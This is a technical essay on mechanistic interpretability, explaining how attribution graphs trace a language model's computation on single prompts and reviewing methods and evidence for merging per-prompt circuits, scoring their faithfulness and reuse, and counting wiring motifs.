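# From single-prompt attribution graphs to circuits that hold across inputs

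## What an attribution graph shows, and why it covers one prompt

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a neural network's outputs by the steps of its internal computation. Researchers look for circuits, which are small sets of units and the connections between them that together produce some behaviour. An attribution graph is one way to find a circuit in a language model. The researcher picks one prompt and one predicted word, and the graph shows which internal features contributed to that word and by what routes.

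Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the method in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build the graphs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

Each attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt, which is usually less than the researcher wants. Someone who studies a sentence about Dallas hopes to learn how the model answers questions about state capitals in general. The graph may contain both a mechanism that the model uses routinely and features that were active only because of the wording, but it doesn't show which is which.

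### The parts of the model

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. At each token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer adds to, from the first to the last. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions, called its attention pattern, and uses these weights to copy a transformed version of the information at those positions to the current one. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work within a single position, through a large bank of neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities.

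All these parts add their outputs to the same stream. The input to any part is therefore a sum of earlier parts' outputs, and we can ask how much each earlier part contributed.

Most neurons respond to many unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so researchers use features as the units of attribution instead. A feature is a learned direction in the model's activations that is active on few inputs and often has a describable meaning, such as "Texas". Features come from a transcoder, a sparse substitute for an MLP layer that learns to reproduce the layer's output from the layer's input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

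In the version of Ameisen and colleagues, the feature activations at layer $\ell$ are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

where $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream, $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ is a learned encoder matrix, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The reconstruction of the MLP output adds up the contributions of the features at this layer and below:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

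Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the true output, plus a penalty on active features that keeps the description short. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

### Building the graph for the Dallas prompt

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". A person would reach that answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised the completion from similar sentences in its training data, and we can't tell which from the output alone.

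The first step in building an attribution graph is to replace the model's MLP layers with the cross-layer transcoder. The resulting "replacement model" only approximates the original, and its errors compound from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues tested replacement models for an 18-layer research model on a varied set of prompts, after removing the very easy predictions. The best one matched the original model's next token on 50% of the prompts.

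To get an exact match, the researchers then adapt the replacement model to a single prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and normalization denominators (the numbers by which the model rescales the stream before a part takes it as input), and freeze both. At each layer and position, they also record the gap between the true MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction and add it back as a constant, which becomes an error node in the graph. The resulting "local replacement model" reproduces every activation and logit of the original on this prompt, but a match isn't guaranteed on other prompts. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function closely around one point and becomes less accurate farther away.

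Freezing has a second purpose. With attention and normalization held constant, and with the transcoder standing in for the MLPs, everything that lies between one feature and the next is linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ then has a clear definition:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell})^{T}\, J\, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

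Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source on this prompt, and $J$ describes how a change in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and the source's position would affect the stream at the target's layer and position if every nonlinear part stayed frozen. The edge is the source's activation times the strength of all direct paths to the target, through the residual stream or attention heads. Paths through other features count as chains of edges. A feature's incoming edges add up to its input before the threshold, so the edges into a "Texas" feature divide its input among the "Dallas" features, other features, the token embeddings and the error nodes. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a trace that reaches one stops there.

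The researcher also has to decide which output to explain. By default, *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for the method (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025), starts from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if they make up 95% of the probability. Users can also trace from another quantity, such as the difference between two logits.

Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so pruning follows. The algorithm takes absolute values and scales each node's incoming edges to sum to one. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, then

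$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

gives the summed strength of all paths, of any length, between each pair of nodes. From $B$ the algorithm computes every node's influence on the outputs. It keeps the top nodes that together carry about 80% of this influence, and then the edges that carry about 98% of what remains. Typically the number of nodes falls tenfold and the number of edges about five-hundredfold. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary, and they make a difference. For one prompt about an acronym, the 80% setting left 55 nodes and a 95% setting left 236. When two pruned graphs differ in a feature, then, the feature may have been at work in both and merely fallen below the line in one.

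In the last step, the researcher manually groups nodes in the pruned graph that seem to do the same job into supernodes, each treated as one node. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering and found no method that covered all the groupings they needed, though later work such as *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes ways to reduce the labour. The groupings depend on the prompt. In a graph for the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts go into one supernode, because it matters only that the word begins with D. There would be no reason to expect the same grouping on a prompt about digital cameras.

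For the Dallas prompt, the finished diagram contains a "Dallas" supernode that promotes "Texas", and a "capital" supernode that promotes "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both promote "say Austin", which raises the logit of the answer. The diagram also contains a shortcut that skips the intermediate "Texas" step.

The diagram describes the local replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about Haiku until someone tests it by intervening on Haiku itself. Lindsey and colleagues inhibited each supernode by clamping its features to a negative multiple of their original values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals instead. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but had little effect on "Texas". They then replaced Dallas with Oakland in the sentence, built a second graph, and found "California"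 and "say Sacramento" in the corresponding places. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

I would not treat this example as typical, because attribution graphs are not always legible. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes. Some of the agreement in the tests is also guaranteed by the method, because with attention frozen, an edge's direct effect on the next feature has to nearly match the graph's prediction. The effects further along the chain, and especially on the model's output, are much more informative.

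### What ties the graph to its prompt

Only features active on the prompt appear as nodes, and transcoder features tend to be narrower than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, as a true "say during" feature would be, but found none. Each feature was active on only some of the prompts, and larger transcoders had more specific features. Two graphs can therefore both contain a supernode labelled "say during" but share few of the features inside it. Features that were suppressed on the prompt don't appear unless the researcher adds them, even if their suppression affected the output.

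Every edge that crosses from one position to another depends on the frozen attention patterns. If a word in the prompt changes, a head may attend elsewhere, and the edge between the same two features may change or disappear. The graph also doesn't show why a head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show that the head attends to "Sally" because that word followed "Aunt" the last time. In this example, the method holds fixed the part of the computation that would carry over to other names and sentences. The frozen normalization denominators and the error nodes also take new values on every prompt. One component of an edge, the virtual weight, is the same on every prompt. It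 is the strength of the residual-stream path between the two features.

Each node in an attribution graph is a feature at a particular token position. If rephrasing the question moves "Dallas" from ninth to fourth position, no node for Dallas in the new graph matches a node in the old one, even if the features are identical. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which compares several phrasings of one fact, therefore tracks features and sums each feature's scores over all positions before comparing prompts. As a result, it does not distinguish a feature active on the subject of a sentence from the same feature active on the last word.

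The output chosen for tracing determines what remains after pruning. A graph traced from the "Austin" logit contains whatever raises that logit, including features that would raise the logit of any city name. Tracing from the difference between the "Austin" and "Sacramento" logits instead gives those features little weight.

### Coarser circuits, and how to score them

Many studies of circuits use larger units than features, most often components. Each attention head or whole MLP block is then one node, and an edge means that one component receives another's output through the residual stream. Some studies use smaller units than components without training a transcoder. *ADAG* (2026), for example, traces the city–state–capital questions through individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. From here on, a per-prompt circuit is the set of units, of any size, that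 attribution marks as important on a single prompt.

The basic test of whether a unit or connection matters is ablation, which means removing it or replacing its value and seeing what changes. The replacement can be zero, the average value over a dataset, or the value from a corrupted prompt, which is nearly identical to the original but calls for a different answer. For example, the clean prompt "The keys on the cabinet" calls for a plural verb, and changing "keys" to "key" gives a corrupted prompt that calls for a singular one. Zero is the riskiest replacement because it can push the model into a state it never normally reaches and break it even when the ablated unit was unimportant.

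Testing edges one at a time is slow. GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, has 32,491 of them at the component level. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every ablation at once from gradients. For an edge from $u$ to $v$ the score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{T}\, \nabla_v L$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and the corrupted prompt, and $\nabla_v L$ measures how sensitive the loss is to the input of $v$ on the clean prompt. The estimate fails where the loss happens to be flat at the clean prompt, since the score is then near zero even for an edge whose corruption would do damage. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, repaired this with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over $n$ points on the straight line from the corrupted token embeddings $z'$ to the clean ones $z$:

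$$(z'_u - z_u)^{T}\, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial L\left(z' + \frac{k}{n}(z - z')\right)}{\partial z_v}$$

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a variant of EAP-IG has the best average result on MIB, a benchmark for methods that find circuits. Researchers usually use such methods to score edges over a whole dataset of prompt pairs and derive one circuit for the task. Keeping the scores for each pair separate gives a per-prompt circuit with the same formula.

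Faithfulness measures how much of the model's behaviour a circuit retains when everything outside it has been ablated. Hanna and colleagues compute it as

$$\frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

with $b$ the whole model's performance on the clean prompts, $b'$ its performance on the corrupted ones, and $m$ the performance of the circuit with all other edges corrupted. If the model scores 0.8 on clean prompts and 0 on corrupted ones, and the circuit alone scores 0.6, its faithfulness is 0.75. They aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.85. The supernode diagrams drawn from attribution graphs have no such number attached. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure it, because the diagrams leave out dull but necessary features, such as those that register that a prompt is a piece of arithmetic.

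To compare two circuits with each other, studies mostly use Jaccard overlap, the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(C_1, C_2) = \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|}$$

Overlap runs from 0 for circuits with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. Two circuits of 60 units that share 30 have an overlap of only one third, because they contain 90 distinct units in total. High overlap doesn't prove that a circuit is good. In experiments by Hanna and colleagues, EAP and EAP-IG circuits both had high node overlap with circuits that earlier researchers had found by direct intervention, but the EAP-IG circuits were more faithful on many of the tasks.

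### Four things "this circuit is general" can mean

Calling a circuit general may mean that the same units recur across prompts, which is the easiest claim to check because it only takes counting. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) counts how often features recur in graphs that explain how a model encodes concepts such as toxicity or sentiment. Across 100 prompts per concept, the features that best predicted the concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature, while the outer parts of the graphs differed between prompts. But recurrence is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. For example, if all the prompts begin with "Fact:", features for that word will recur too.

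A stricter claim is that the same connections recur, so that wherever "Texas" and "say Austin" are both active, one promotes the other. That rules out units that merely keep each other company. But a failure to find the same connections doesn't show that the mechanism differs. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 component circuits from five small models for a single copying task, varying only how common the copied tokens were in the training data. The circuits had different edges. Yet edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones and vice versa, and in all but the smallest model a core of widely shared edges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The extraction method had picked different members from a pool of interchangeable circuits. (Their units were components, so the result leaves open whether features would behave the same way.)

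The Dallas and Oakland graphs suggest another claim, that different features can fill the same roles on different prompts. The "Texas" and "California" features occupy the same place in the diagram, and most people would call this one mechanism whatever the Jaccard overlap. This may be the most interesting sense of "mechanism", but it is also the easiest to fool oneself about, because a person assigned the roles. Anyone who has just drawn the Dallas diagram will be inclined to group the Oakland features to match. Testing the claim requires a rule for assigning roles that doesn't depend on the other graph.

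The claim that a circuit holds across inputs may also mean that the same intervention has the same effect on new prompts. The California swap is a small example, in which features identified on one prompt had the predicted effect on another. This is evidence about the model itself, which comparing diagrams cannot provide. However, Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their values, or well above their usual activations, before the output changed. A strong enough intervention might change the answer through a mechanism the model never uses on its own.

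Nearly any combination of the four claims can be true while the rest are false, and papers that report a "shared" or "general" circuit often establish one claim but word it as another.

Ameisen and colleagues, who developed the method, acknowledged that their graphs are valid only locally, while the field's ideal is a circuit valid everywhere. Later in 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind reviewed circuit research. By then other groups had repeated the Dallas analysis on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and had again found a "Texas" step alongside shortcuts from Dallas straight to Austin. The review still describes attribution graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. They can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it computes x + y. Earlier general findings about arithmetic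 often came from studying many related prompts together and distilling what they share. The review lists as an open question whether researchers can automate this by merging attribution graphs, or get a more global picture of the circuit in some other way.

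## Merging graphs and counting what recurs

One way to extend attribution graphs beyond a single prompt is to build a graph for each of several prompts and merge them. Features that matter on most of the prompts stay in the merged graph, while features that matter on only one drop out or get a low score. If the prompts ask the same thing in different words, merging should cancel the effects of the wording and leave the mechanism.

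Before merging graphs, the researcher has to decide which of their nodes count as the same and how to combine those nodes' scores. A poor choice in either step can suggest recurrence that isn't in the model or hide recurrence that is.

### Matching nodes across prompts

The graphs for two phrasings of a sentence rarely share nodes because their token positions differ, so *Circuit-Diff* sums each feature's scores over positions. The sum discards location and can also misrank units in two ways, which Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) describe in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*. If a unit raises the score of the right answer at one position and lowers it at another, the effects cancel and the unit looks unimportant. A unit with a small effect at every position can also rank above a unit with a large effect at a single position.

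They measured both errors for the component-level edges of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, the model completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with the name that has appeared only once. For the first error, they ranked the edges by a rule that allows cancellation and by one that doesn't. The two lists of the top 1% differed in 17.1% of their edges, while lists made by the same rule on different samples of prompts differed in only 3.9%. For the second error, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%. This may affect features less than heads or MLP blocks, since a feature is usually active at only a few positions.

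Their alternative, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), gives an edge a separate score at every position and also scores the connections that cross positions inside an attention head. A head computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at each position it can attend to. The queries and keys determine where the head attends, and the values determine what it copies. To score these connections, PEAP replaces one of the vectors with its counterpart from the corrupted prompt, calculates how the head's output would change, and multiplies that change by a gradient, as ordinary EAP does. Because queries and keys get separate scores, PEAP can trace why a head attended to a position, which an attribution graph with frozen attention can't show.

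Haklay and colleagues first tried PEAP on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 41. The position-aware circuits were about as faithful as ordinary ones but had orders of magnitude fewer edges, because an ordinary circuit must include an edge at all positions or at none. All these prompts have the same length and the same kind of word in each place, so the researchers could average the scores across prompts at each position.

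For prompts of different lengths, they use a schema, which divides every prompt into labelled spans. In the example above, "war" fills the role of subject, and in another prompt "Black Plague" fills the same role with two words. The merged graph then has one position per role. An edge $e$ between a component in one role and a component in another gets the score

$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D}\; \sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

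where $D$ is the set of prompts, $f_x(e)$ contains all the token-level edges in prompt $x$ that run between those two spans, and $g_x$ is their ordinary score. In words, the method sums within a role and averages over prompts. To test the merged circuit, the researchers expand it back into token-level edges on each prompt and ablate everything else. On three tasks and two models, circuits built with schemas were more faithful for their size than circuits without positions. Schemas written by a language model did about as well as those written by people.

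A schema requires every prompt to have the same roles in the same order. It would handle "the state containing Dallas" and "the state containing San Francisco", but not a rephrasing that moves the city to the front. It also matches "Dallas" with "San Francisco" even if the model processes them differently. This is still less risky than grouping features into supernodes by hand, because the schema matches only positions in the prompts, and each component is compared with itself.

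Layers can cause a similar mismatch. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* points out that single-layer transcoders tend to learn a separate version of the same feature at each layer, whereas a cross-layer transcoder can represent it once. Two graphs built with single-layer transcoders may therefore appear to differ only because pruning kept the layer-10 version of a feature on one prompt and the layer-11 version on the other.

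### Rules for combining the scores

After matching, each feature has a list of scores, one per prompt. Taking the mean is the obvious way to combine them, but the result is hard to interpret if the prompts trigger several mechanisms, because it blends the mechanisms into one graph that may describe none of them. Expected residual attribution is based on the same averaging, applied to connections over a large dataset.

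Other rules consider only whether a feature appears in each per-prompt circuit. The union keeps every feature that appears in at least one circuit, and the intersection keeps those that appear in all of them. More prompts can only enlarge the union and shrink the intersection, so with a thousand prompts the union may contain most of the model and the intersection may be empty. A consensus circuit falls between the two by keeping the features that appear in at least a share $P$ of the per-prompt circuits, though there is no natural value for $P$.

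*Circuit-Diff* pools scores with a power mean. The method's main use is to find the features connected with a fact. It edits the model's weights so that, for example, the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it builds a graph before and after the edit. A feature gets a high score if its activation and its influence on the answer both changed. To pool over several phrasings of the fact, the tool divides each feature's summed score by the median for that prompt, so that a prompt with large scores overall doesn't dominate. It discards features whose activation rose on some phrasings and fell on others. The pooled score of feature $i$ over $m$ prompts is then

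$$\left( \frac{1}{m} \sum_{p} \Phi_i(p)^{\rho} \right)^{1/\rho}$$

where $\Phi_i(p)$ is the normalised score on prompt $p$. With $\rho = 1$ this would be the ordinary mean. The tool reports the value for $\rho = 1/2$ as "breadth" and the value for $\rho = 2$ as "peak".

Suppose that on four phrasings feature A scores 1, 1, 1, 1 and feature B scores 4, 0, 0, 0. For B, the square roots add up to 2, a quarter of that is 0.5, and squaring gives a breadth of 0.25. The squares add up to 16, a quarter of that is 4, and the root gives a peak of 2. If any score above zero puts a feature into the per-prompt circuit, the rules treat the two features as follows:

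| Rule | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Union | kept | kept |
| Intersection | kept | dropped |
| Consensus, $P$ = 50% | kept | dropped |
| Breadth ($\rho$ = 1/2) | 1 | 0.25 |
| Peak ($\rho$ = 2) | 1 | 2 |

More generally, a feature that scores $s$ on a fraction $f$ of the prompts and zero on the rest has a mean of $fs$, a breadth of $f^2 s$ and a peak of $\sqrt{f}\, s$. Breadth therefore penalises rare features without excluding them. If B scored above 16 on its one phrasing, it would rank above A on breadth too. *Circuit-Diff* releases the pooling tool without evaluating it, so it is still unknown which exponent better picks out features with a causal effect.

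All these rules treat a zero as absence, but a feature may be missing from a graph only because it fell just below the pruning threshold. *CIRCUS* (2026) addresses this by pruning a single prompt's graph under many different settings and recording the share of settings in which each edge survives. The calculation is the same as for a consensus circuit, with settings in place of prompts. An edge that survives every setting is a stable part of that prompt's graph, but it may still be absent from another prompt's graph. This check, run before merging, would at least separate the features a prompt doesn't use from those that pruning barely cut.

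A feature can recur for an uninteresting reason, even when the recurrence is measured well. *Circuit-Diff* counts how often the top features for the Eiffel Tower edit reappear among the top features for other edits in a pool of 25. One feature, which is active on phrases like "Grand Palais at Paris", appears for four edits, all to facts about France. Another appears for twelve unrelated edits, so a simple count would rank it above the Paris feature. But it has no readable meaning, and it sits in the layers and at the position where the editing method writes its changes, so it probably tracks the editing itself.

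### Why coarse units recur and fine ones do not

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested consensus circuits on six tasks and five models. The tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects in a passage, and two sets of multiple-choice science exam questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge). The models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and had at most 4 billion parameters.

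For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers scored every unit with EAP-IG and took the top $K$ percent as the per-prompt circuit $C_i$. They did this once with components as units, of which the models have between 234 and 1,188, and once with individual MLP neurons, of which they have between 229,376 and 350,208. The consensus circuit at threshold $P$ is

$$S_P = \left\{ c : \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[c \in C_i] \ge P \right\}$$

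and the measure of recurrence is the average share of a per-prompt circuit that the consensus circuit covers:

$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

If every per-prompt circuit had 20 units, and on average 15 of them belonged to the consensus circuit, Reuse@$P$ would be 75%.

With $K$ = 10% and $P$ = 50%, median reuse was 88.6% for components and 3.9% for neurons, so the consensus circuit leaves out about 96% of a typical neuron circuit. Neuron reuse is still above chance. If each prompt's circuit were a random tenth of the neurons, practically no neuron would appear in half of the 1,000 circuits, and reuse would be zero. Raising the threshold to 85% lowered mean reuse to 60.8% for components and practically zero for neurons.

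A unit can recur without doing anything for the task, so Li and Subramani also set the whole consensus circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. Removing that much of a network would do damage wherever one cut, so they compared the result with the ablation of a random control, a set of the same size and composition drawn from outside the circuit. They define necessity as

$$\frac{\text{acc}(\text{control ablated}) - \text{acc}(\text{circuit ablated})}{\text{acc}(\text{intact model})}$$

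It averaged 0.56 for components and 0.49 for neurons. In other words, ablating the consensus circuit cost about half of the model's original accuracy on top of whatever the control cost. On Boolean logic, necessity was low even though component reuse was high, which shows that a recurring circuit need not matter for the task. (Four of the five models were right on only 57–72% of these true-or-false questions to begin with.)

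The researchers next tested specificity by comparing the accuracy a task lost when they ablated its own circuit with the average it lost when they ablated the other five tasks' circuits. Ablating the task's own circuit reduced accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more when the circuits were made of neurons, but by only 0.7 points more when they were made of components. Removing the addition components hurt addition about as much as removing the science-question components. Component circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56, whereas neuron circuits overlapped only between the two sets of science questions.

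Simple arithmetic explains a good part of the component result. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 attention heads, so the top 10% contains 24 components. EAP-IG scores the MLP blocks so highly that they make up nearly all of these, with an average of 23.7 of the 24 on addition. Any two sets of 24 blocks drawn from the same 26 must share at least 22, whatever the prompts. Ablating such a circuit removes almost all the model's MLP computation, which would damage any task. The random control can't include a similar share of MLP blocks, because only two remain outside the circuit. The necessity of these component circuits may therefore partly reflect the model's general dependence on its MLP blocks.

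Li and Subramani looked for a task-specific part in each circuit by splitting each pair of component circuits into shared components and components exclusive to one task, this time with $P$ = 100%. Only addition had one. Ablating its exclusive components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For every other task, ablating the exclusive components hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, made up of 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head mostly attended to the start of the text, a common default when a head has nothing to copy. The other two attended to task-relevant words on every task.

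The paper also considers a more favourable interpretation, in which the model has learned a few general operations, such as looking something up earlier in the prompt, and uses the same components for many tasks. The shared core would then be worth studying for its own sake. Earlier researchers interpreted overlap this way when they found that the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. But Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between addition and science questions, so overlap between two related tasks needs to be compared with overlap between unrelated ones before it counts as evidence of a shared algorithm. High reuse also isn't a sign that a task is well learned. In the training checkpoints of another model, OLMo-2-1B, reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined.

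The choice of attribution method mattered more than the choice of task. The researchers repeated everything with relevance patching (RelP), which also multiplies activation differences by gradients but, much like an attribution graph, treats attention patterns and normalization as constants when it computes them. The contrast between the sizes of unit remained, with a median reuse of 78.4% for components and 4.5% for neurons. But the circuits themselves were different. For the same task and model, the EAP-IG and RelP component circuits had an average overlap of only 0.23, well below the 0.56 between the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks. The RelP component circuits also had an average necessity of only 0.11. Merging over prompts can remove the accidents of individual prompts, but it can't remove a bias of the attribution method, which is present on every prompt. (The choice of ablation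 made little difference. Replacing activations with their averages instead of zero gave accuracy drops that correlated at 0.97 for component circuits.)

Features are supposed to correspond to meaningful concepts, so they might be expected to be both consistent and specific. An appendix to the paper tests this on Gemma-2-2B with features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which resemble transcoders but reconstruct an activation from itself. Mean reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model and at least 91% for components on every task. Most of the gain over neurons came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. Ablating a task's own features removed 28.3% more of its baseline accuracy than ablating another task's features, nearly the same difference as for neurons. The feature circuits averaged 226 units, about a tenth of the 2,242 in the neuron circuits.

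Larger sets of features often split one feature into several narrower ones, which could lower reuse. The researchers repeated the test on three tasks with SAEs four times as large, and reuse stayed the same on two and fell slightly on addition. They didn't test transcoder features, so the result applies to attribution graphs only by analogy.

The IOI result in this appendix is the most direct evidence on whether counting recurring features finds mechanisms. The consensus rule kept 256 features, each shared by at least half of the IOI prompts. When Li and Subramani ablated all of them, the model still got every answer right. When they instead ablated the top 10% of features for each individual prompt, the probability of the correct name fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ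 from prompt to prompt. The comparison isn't quite even, since a per-prompt set contains at least four times as many features. But if they are right, the consensus rule kept the features that encode the template and discarded those that select the name.

The capital-city prompts would probably show the same problem. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons and takes part in many computations, so it is likely to matter on every prompt about capitals, for reasons that may differ each time. It will matter on arithmetic prompts as well. But the "Texas" feature matters for Dallas and not for Oakland. In a balanced set of prompts about all fifty states, each state's feature would appear in about 2% of the circuits, so a 50% threshold would drop every one of them. The merged circuit would keep "capital", "say a capital" and perhaps a feature for the word "Fact", but it would lack the step where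 the model works out the state. Lowering the threshold to 2% would restore the state features, along with everything else that appears on one prompt in fifty. The researcher would first have to group the state features into one unit to recover the middle step by counting.

Low reuse among fine units doesn't prove that the mechanism changes from prompt to prompt, because redundant neurons or features, like the interchangeable components that Makou and colleagues found, would also lower Reuse@$P$.

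### Counting wiring patterns

If the features that fill a role change with the prompt, one option is to ignore which features they are and count only the patterns of connections between them. Biologists do this with gene networks when they look for network motifs, small patterns of connections that occur more often than chance would predict. The usual patterns are triads, the 16 ways directed edges can connect three nodes. In one triad, the feedforward loop, A connects to B, B connects to C, and A also connects directly to C. The Dallas diagram contains a feedforward loop, since "Dallas" promotes "say Austin" both through "Texas" and directly.

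To find out whether a triad is overrepresented, the researcher counts it in the real graph and in many randomised graphs, known together as the null model. As *Studying and Improving Graph Neural Network-based Motif Estimation* (2025) defines it, the score of a pattern $H$ in a graph $G$ is

$$Z(H) = \frac{C(H, G) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $C(H, G)$ is the number of occurrences in $G$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the number in the randomised graphs. If a graph has 500 feedforward loops, and the randomised graphs have 300 on average with a standard deviation of 40, the score is 5. The 16 scores together form a profile of the graph. Larger graphs tend to have larger scores, so analysts rescale the profiles to the same length before comparing them.

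The result depends on which properties the randomised graphs share with the real one. They normally keep each node's number of connections, because otherwise a few highly connected nodes could make a pattern look special. For attribution graphs, they also need to exclude cycles, including pairs of nodes that point at each other, because the real graph's edges only run forward through the model. Randomised graphs that contain cycles will usually have fewer feedforward loops as a result, so the real graph looks rich in these loops merely because its edges all run forward.

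Michael J. Kenney applied motif analysis to attribution graphs with Circuit-Motifs, a community project listed by Neuronpedia (2026), a platform for exploring language models' features and attribution graphs. Feedforward loops were overrepresented in all 99 graphs, whose prompts ranged from arithmetic to creative writing, and motif profiles were similar across kinds of task. Kenney describes the null model as keeping all edges pointing forward, but he also reports that cycles and two-way connections were much rarer in the real graphs than in the randomised ones. If all edges pointed forward, neither set of graphs would contain any. The constraint therefore probably didn't hold, and part of the surplus of feedforward loops may arise simply because edges in the real graphs point forward. The residual stream could explain more of the surplus, because it lets every feature write directly to every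 later layer. Wherever A influences B and B influences C, A can usually influence C directly too. If these are the reasons the pattern appears in all 99 graphs, it reflects the transformer architecture and can't distinguish one mechanism from another.

*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares the graphs of correct and incorrect answers. The researchers had Llama-3 8B Instruct answer questions from retrieved documents, then built 500 graphs for correct answers and 500 for incorrect ones on each of three datasets. They merged all the features at a token into one node. The graphs of correct answers had longer paths, more edges and a smaller share of disconnected triads, which are groups of three nodes with no edges between them. The researchers interpret this as better-organised reasoning.

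But these are raw shares, without a comparison to randomised graphs, and the number of edges alone could explain the difference. If each pair of nodes is connected independently with probability $p$, then $(1-p)^3$ of all triads are disconnected. That is 73% at $p$ = 0.1 and 51% at $p$ = 0.2, even though neither graph has any organisation. Guo and colleagues also interpret another triad inconsistently. They define a "branch" as two nodes that point to the same third node, which suggests that information is merging. But when they report that correct answers have more branches, they take it to mean that nodes distribute information to several others.

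A structural difference between graphs can be useful even if we can't explain it. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds an attribution graph for each step of a model's written reasoning, extracts the graph's structural properties, and trains a classifier to predict from them whether the step is correct. Such a classifier could work even if the structure is only correlated with errors, for example because harder steps produce both larger graphs and more mistakes.

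Biologists have argued for two decades about how much a motif reveals about function. Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006), in *Network motifs*, simulated the bi-fan, in which two regulators each control the same two genes. They gave steady and pulsed inputs to five variants based on examples from baker's yeast, and concluded that structure does not determine function. Ahnert and Fink (2016), in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, accept that a motif's wiring does not strongly determine which patterns of gene activity it produces. But after examining all 104 distinct three-node motifs in a model where each gene is either on or off, they argue that the wiring does determine more general properties, such as how varied the lengths of the repeating cycles can be.

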